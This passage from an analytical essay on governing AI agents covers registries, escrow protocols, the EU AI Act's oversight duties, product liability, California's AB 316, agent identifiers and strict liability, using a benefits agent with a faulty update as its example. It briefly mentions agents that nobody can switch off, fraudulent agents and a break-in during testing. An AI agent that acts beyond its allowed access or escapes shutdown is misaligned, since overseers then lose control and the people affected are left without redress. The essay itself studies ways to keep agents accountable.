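*ERC-8004* is their example of a response to the missing addressee. It sets up public registers of agents' identities, their reputations and independent checks on their work. An agent that isn't registered can't build a reputation or be discovered through the system. In their interview study, Hu and colleagues add that the amount of checking can depend on the stakes, with less for ordering a pizza than for a medical diagnosis.

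Such a register would help people decide which agents to deal with, but it does less for accountability because it identifies agents and not the people behind them. Hu and Rong present it as a strength that the scheme never depends on finding a human. But an appeals panel that looked up the agent behind a wrongly stopped payment would find a number and a list of reviews, but nobody who could explain the decision or pay the household. *Hyperdimensional* proposes a fuller system, in which an agent's identifier leads to its human user if it has one. Agents without a user would have their own identifiers, so that others could exclude the criminal ones from legitimate business and freeze their assets.

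*ERC-8183* governs how agents get paid. It is meant to help with the incapacitation gap by preventing agents that nobody can switch off from earning money through the system for bad work. If the office hires an agent to translate 500 letters for €1,000, the money goes into a holding account run by a program, which releases it only when an evaluator confirms that the work is satisfactory. An optional rule can block the funding of a job if the agent's reputation is too low.

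This protects customers better than it protects anyone else. If a criminal hires an agent to send 500 fake rent demands and an accomplice acts as evaluator, the accomplice can truthfully confirm that the agent sent them. The agent then gets its €1,000 under the rules as written. To protect the recipients, somebody would have to write a rule about the job's purpose, which is much harder for software to check than an evaluator's approval.

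### Leaving, cheating and writing the rules

An agent can avoid these rules by going where they don't apply. Hu and Rong call this *enforcement migration* and compare it to Bitcoin miners moving their computers abroad after China banned mining in 2021. But they argue that this problem is easier to address than pursuing anonymous owners, because relatively few people and companies build the infrastructure agents depend on.

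The strength of this argument depends on what an agent would lose by leaving. A translation agent that needs customers has a strong reason to stay where it has them and is well regarded, but a thief's agent needs neither customers nor a good reputation. Protocol rules will therefore tend to work best on agents whose owners want to do honest business, and these were already the easiest to govern.

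Agents, or the people behind them, may also stay and cheat. Hu and Fangting explore this through speculative design, imagining an Ethereum standard from 2035 that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. With the help of language models, they then play both the standard's attackers and its defenders. Attackers fake an owner's death to steal her agents. Because valuable agents transfer automatically when their owner dies, others also have a reason to kill her. The defenders add witnesses, waiting periods and identity checks, and gradually rebuild the institutions that blockchains were supposed to make unnecessary. In the last round, an agent acquires a fictitious owner whose documents are all in order, though nobody can arrange to meet him.

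This is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how often such a rule would fail, and the defenders could have answered the last move with another check. But it does expose a general weakness, because a protocol can confirm that a record has the right form without ensuring that a real person will turn up and answer questions, which accountability requires.

The people who write the rules also gain a great deal of power. Processor manufacturers, blockchain developers and certification bodies would decide what every agent can do, and the public has less control over them than over the regulators they would partly replace. Hu and Rong's four conditions (legitimacy, contestability, transparency and non-domination) are meant to limit this power, but they are hard to meet in the case of someone who has received a fake rent demand.

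*Legitimacy* is the hardest to establish. A building code that requires fire exits limits what architects can do, but it has the backing of an elected authority. Blockchain communities often vote instead, and people who hold more of the currency get more votes. If three investors hold 53% of it, they can outvote 10,000 others, and the tenant with the fake letter has no vote. Hu and Rong acknowledge that such votes favour the rich, attract few participants and exclude everyone who holds no currency.

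For *contestability*, they suggest *sunset clauses*, which make a rule lapse after a fixed time, and procedures for upgrading rules. If a rule lapsed after two years, the tenant's representatives could then argue for a better one, but the agent's backers could also argue for a weaker one.

For *transparency*, the tenant would need a plain-language explanation of what the protocol permits. *Non-domination* is hard to guarantee because, according to research on decentralised organisations, control tends to return gradually to a few parties.

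Hu and Rong's best answer to the problem of power is that the designers are easier to reach than the agents' owners. A processor manufacturer has a head office, and a legislature can require it to consult the public, explain its choices and accept appeals. Hu and Rong accept that policy would then move "upstream" rather than disappear. This also means that protocols can't replace the law where the law is weak. If the core developers are volunteers in 30 countries, some anonymous, a parliament may again have trouble finding anyone to question.

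## How law keeps a person answerable for an agent

A law can specify in advance that whoever sells or uses an agent must answer for it, even though a parliament may have trouble summoning an anonymous volunteer. The law can also hold someone liable without proof of carelessness, bar a defendant from blaming the machine, or require agents to carry an identity. Some lawyers would go further and create a legal entity for the agent.

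### Duties set in advance

The EU AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for *high-risk* systems. These include systems that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for benefits, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them, as worded in Statewatch's *Annex I*. The benefits agent is clearly high-risk. It would still be high-risk if it only flagged suspicious claims for a caseworker, because a flag can delay or suspend someone's claim, as the European Commission's *Essential Services* page explains. A tool that only summarises medical reports escapes most of the duties, as long as the caseworker must review the relevant information in the reports herself.

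The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, which uses it. Here, the vendor is the provider and the benefits office is the deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page describes the vendor's main duty concerning governability. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand each system's limits, spot anomalies, override or reverse its output, and halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar. The safeguards must suit the system's level of autonomy, and their goal is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. This comes close to Leveson's four conditions for control, since it covers a goal, a model of the system, observation and a means of acting.

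The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the office's duties. The office must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the agent, suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and tell claimants that the office is using such a system. Monitoring may do more good than the button, since most of the faulty update's damage came before anyone noticed it.

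These rules leave gaps, though. The office must keep the agent's logs for at least six months, but only the logs it controls, and the contractor may hold the rest. Neither article specifies how much time a person needs to check a decision. A caseworker could have plenty of training and authority but only 18 seconds for each decision, and a regulator would have to argue afterwards that she lacked "necessary support".

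None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts. A system already in use by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits office that installed its agent in November 2027 and never redesigned it could therefore have an extra 32 months to comply.

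It is also unclear how much a system can change before new duties arise. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reports that the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on "substantial modification" in June 2026. This matters for the benefits agent because people change it mainly through updates.

### When the deployer becomes the provider

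Duties can move from one organisation to another. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose.

If a small town buys a general office assistant and sets it to decide benefit claims, the town replaces the seller as the provider of that system. The seller must normally give the town technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and allow access for testing, but not if it has clearly specified that its product is not to be changed into a high-risk system.

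One sentence in the terms of sale could thus leave the town answerable for an agent it can't examine. The town has little cause to complain because it ignored a warning, but its claimants never saw that warning.

The vendor in the benefits office has its own suppliers, including the laboratory that provides the model. The Act requires the vendor and the laboratory to agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the laboratory will provide. Since the Omnibus, breaching this duty can lead to a fine. The requirement addresses part of the problem of many hands, because the vendor can't explain a failure in the model without information from the laboratory.

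### Who can ask the questions

The Act also creates forums with enforcement powers. The Omnibus lets the AI Office enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and order it to preserve data. If the company refuses to cooperate, the AI Office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay. METR had none of these powers when it investigated OpenAI's agents by invitation.

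The AI Office's powers mainly cover companies that develop both the model and the system built on it. The vendor uses another company's model, so it would normally answer to a national authority instead. Both regulators might have lacked the power to investigate the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, because the Act exempts most testing before a system goes on the market.

Claimants have a narrower route under Article 86 of the Act, which lets people demand an explanation from the deployer if a high-risk system's output led to a decision that seriously affects them. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A household can therefore ask the office for an explanation, but the office can explain the faulty update only if the vendor has explained it to them.

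Singapore has chosen a voluntary approach. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. It advises organisations to set limits beforehand on what an agent can do, to make people meaningfully accountable for it, to use technical controls such as testing and monitoring, and to help users act responsibly. An office that followed it might bar an agent, before launch, from stopping a payment without a person's approval.

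Singapore's framework is more specific to agents than the EU rules. The EU's Omnibus includes "Agentic AI" as an emerging technology in a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, but that entry creates no special duties for those who run agents. Singapore's framework, however, has no penalties of its own. It can help a careful office keep control and assign duties, but it gives claimants no forum if an office ignores it.

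### Liability without fault

These duties may prevent harm, but they don't compensate people who are harmed. For compensation, EU law relies partly on *strict liability*, under which a party must pay for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies this idea to software, including AI. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

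This covers Matthias's galloping robotic dog. If the dog was less safe than people are entitled to expect, its manufacturer has to pay, whether or not anyone deserves blame. When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must also consider the effects of its ability to learn after it goes on sale.

The directive also covers faulty updates. A manufacturer can ordinarily escape liability if the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market, but not if the defect came from an update under its control. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it fails to comply. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, so there is usually someone in the EU to hold liable.

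The 64 households would probably get nothing under the directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as a missed payment. A claimant who became clinically depressed after losing her rent money might have a claim, but she would still have to show that the agent was defective under the directive and that the defect caused her depression.

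Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. It would be weak for the rare tax records that the benefits agent misread, because the right test would have revealed the problem, even though nobody had reason to run it.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 for claims based on fault, might have helped more with financial losses. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Households with purely financial losses therefore depend on national law, which varies.

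### Barring the excuse that the AI did it

California has taken a more limited step with AB 316, a law in force since 1 January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

This removes one of Nissenbaum's barriers to accountability, the computer as scapegoat. If the benefits office were in California, the vendor couldn't defeat a claim by arguing that the agent had stopped the payments on its own.

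However, AB 316 doesn't make the vendor strictly liable. Plaintiffs still have to prove their case, and the vendor can dispute whether it caused the harm, whether it could have foreseen it, and whether someone else was partly at fault. If the agent misread a combination of records that every reasonable test had missed, the vendor might win by arguing that it couldn't have foreseen the failure, rather than that the agent was autonomous.

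That seems a fair compromise. The agent's behaviour is still useful evidence, because the court may need to know exactly how the agent went wrong, but that behaviour no longer settles the dispute. But the law doesn't help a victim who can't find a defendant, and it doesn't give anyone a way to stop the agent.

### Making agents traceable

Someone who receives a fake rent demand from an unknown agent first has to find out whom to sue. In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues examined three ways to make agents more visible: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier might show which agent is interacting with a website, and a registry could link that identifier to the people behind the agent.

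Identifiers take away some of a user's privacy. A woman who uses an agent to look for a divorce lawyer may not want every website it visits to learn her name. But people harmed by the agent have no one to sue if nobody can find out who she is.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese system meant to avoid this choice by dividing identifying information between two government bodies. The Ministry of Public Security knows who a person is but not which agents they run. The State Information Center can link an agent to a pseudonym but doesn't know whose it is. Websites and other businesses receive neither piece of information.

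To trace a fake rent demand, investigators would need two links:

1. *From the action to the agent.* The service that the agent used has a record, signed with the agent's key, of the request that sent the letter.
2. *From the agent to the person.* A legal authority compels the State Information Center to reveal the pseudonym, and the ministry to reveal whose it is.

He and colleagues argue that only this kind of tracing gives accountability legal force, because "one can watch an anonymous actor in perfect detail and still have no defendant". This is right about compensation claims but a little too strong in general, because a court can order a hosting company to disconnect an agent without knowing who owns it.

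The first link depends on how much the services record. They could ask an agent to identify itself once per session, for every request or for every message. More frequent checks make harmful actions easier to trace, but they let a service build a fuller record of what one agent does. Under the Chinese system, services that require accountability check each request, while other services may accept agents without any check. If the authorities withdraw an agent's credential, the services that check will turn it away at its next request. This gives the authorities some control over the agent, though they can't switch it off.

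The second link protects people from businesses much better than from the state. As He and colleagues admit, nothing mathematical prevents a government from compelling both bodies for an improper reason, though they reply that this would at least leave a record in two places. That record might deter a government answerable to independent courts but would do little to restrain any other.

He et al. suggest asking whether people have more to fear from private companies or from the state. A shopkeeper whose agent buys stock on a large platform may mostly want to hide her identity from the platform. A claimant whose agent files appeals against a government ministry might well prefer an identity system that she controls herself. The paper discusses the EU's digital identity wallet as an example of such a system, since it lets users choose which facts about themselves to reveal.

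Tracing can also lead to the wrong person. If a fraudster pays a student €50 to register an agent in his own name, investigators will find the student, who knows almost nothing about the fraud. He et al. call such a person a "straw principal". A court may reasonably hold the student liable for lending his name, but he can't explain how the fraud worked and probably can't repay the victims.

Some of the paper's authors work for the organisations that run the system. The paper predates the public launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026, so it reports no measurements. It shows how tracing is supposed to work, but not how often it succeeds or how often officials misuse it.

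### A company for the agent

If no human owner can be found, the law could let victims claim compensation from the agent's own assets. Yonathan Arbel and colleagues propose an "Algorithmic Corporation", a legal entity that an agent's victims could sue. Hu and Rong object that this would solve only half the problem, because a court that can address the entity still can't control the running system.

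When a court orders an ordinary company to stop selling a dangerous product, its directors can recall the product and risk punishment if they refuse. An Algorithmic Corporation whose agent nobody can alter may have no such person. The agent might obey the order if its designers had built it to do so, but then the court's control would come from the design, and the legal form would add little.

Compensation is a more realistic aim, but it depends on how much the entity owns. If the entity behind a fraudulent agent has €10,000 and its victims have lost €1 million, they will recover 1% of their losses. A vendor might deliberately set up a company with few assets to keep its own money out of the victims' reach. Dignum's argument against legal personhood for AI applies where the households already have the vendor and the benefits office as defendants, since adding another gives them nothing they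 lacked.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, mentions proposals to combine legal personhood for agents with mandatory insurance. The combination would help more than personhood alone. Victims could recover their losses up to the insured amount, and an insurer that expected to pay for an agent's mistakes might make the agent governable by refusing to cover it unless somebody kept an off switch.

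### Who pays, who explains and who can stop the agent

The table shows how each technique would apply to the faulty update if the relevant law covered the benefits office. These laws wouldn't all cover the office at once.

| Technique | Who pays the households? | Who explains? | Who can stop the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | nobody, beyond the missed benefits that the office owes anyway | the office to claimants; the office and the vendor to regulators | a trained person at the office |
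| Singapore's framework | nobody | people the office has chosen, if it follows the advice | people the office has chosen, if it follows the advice |
| Product Liability Directive | the vendor, but not for purely financial losses | the vendor, if a court orders disclosure | nobody new |
| AB 316 | the vendor or the office, if the households prove their case | the defendants, without the excuse of autonomy | nobody new |
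| Agent identifiers | nobody directly | whoever registered the agent, who may know little | services that reject agents without a valid credential |
| Algorithmic Corporation | the entity, up to what it owns or has insured | possibly nobody who made the relevant choices | nobody new |

The most obvious gap is in the payment column. The office must pay the missed benefits, but a family may also face late-rent charges and overdraft fees. No technique in the table reliably covers these unless the family can prove its case in court, which may cost more than the fees.

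A legislature could fill this gap by making the office pay a fixed sum for each day it wrongly withholds a benefit, whoever caused the mistake. The office could recover the money from the vendor under their contract. Families wouldn't have to prove anything about the software, and the office would have a reason to insist on better tests. Families would still need Article 86, or a similar rule, to get an explanation.

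### Whether liability without control is fair

Strict liability seems unfair to a party that couldn't have prevented the harm. The head of the benefits office can't interpret a neural network, and she may have had no say in the update. The objection is stronger when a volunteer or a small charity has to pay.

To illustrate the difficulty, Shavit and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. It buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan instead, and the user notices too late for a refund. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, the company that deployed the agent could have required approval for purchases, the user could have bought the ingredients himself, and the airline could have asked for a person's consent. Each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues concede that, in the worst case, somebody may be held responsible for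 an outcome they couldn't reasonably have prevented.

"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" argues that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes, so that somebody has a reason to prevent it. It doesn't recommend a particular way to divide accountability, which may be because it was published by OpenAI, a company that would bear some of it.

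The incentive can be strong, but it depends on scale. Suppose testing an update on old claims costs the vendor €5,000 and cuts the chance of a serious fault from 10% to 2%. Such a fault costs each affected household €500 in fees and charges.

| Situation | Households affected | Cost of a fault to the vendor | Expected saving from the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 64 | €0 | €0 |
| Strict liability, one office | 64 | €32,000 | €2,560 |
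| Strict liability, 1,000 copies | 64,000 | €32 million | €2.56 million |
| As above, but the vendor acts through a company with €10,000 | 64,000 | €10,000 | €800 |

A vendor that considered only money would run the test for the national agency but not for the single office, even under strict liability. Its calculation would also leave out a family's fear of eviction, because the vendor doesn't have to pay for that harm. A legal duty to test may therefore work better than liability alone for small deployments. For large ones, the law has to prevent companies from using shell companies without assets to avoid paying damages.

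The best argument for holding people liable for agents they can't control is that the alternative rewards them for giving up control. Two developers might release identical trading agents, one keeping an off switch and the other deliberately destroying the only key that could stop his agent. If both agents cause the same harm and the law holds people liable only for what they can currently control, the developer who kept the off switch pays and the other doesn't.

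Making the second developer pay is also fair to him, since he chose to give up control, like Hart's drunken captain. The same reasoning applies to the benefits office, which didn't have to accept a contract that let updates bypass it, but not to the caseworker, who had no say in the contract and would only end up in a moral crumple zone.

Strict liability also need not imply blame. A court can order the vendor to compensate a family while accepting that its engineers did careful work. Strict liability is therefore easier to defend than punishment without fault. The vendor can also insure against the cost of compensation or include it in the product's price.

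Heavier liability gives a dishonest developer more reason to stay anonymous. If the second developer expects to pay for everything his agent does, he may release the next one under a false name.
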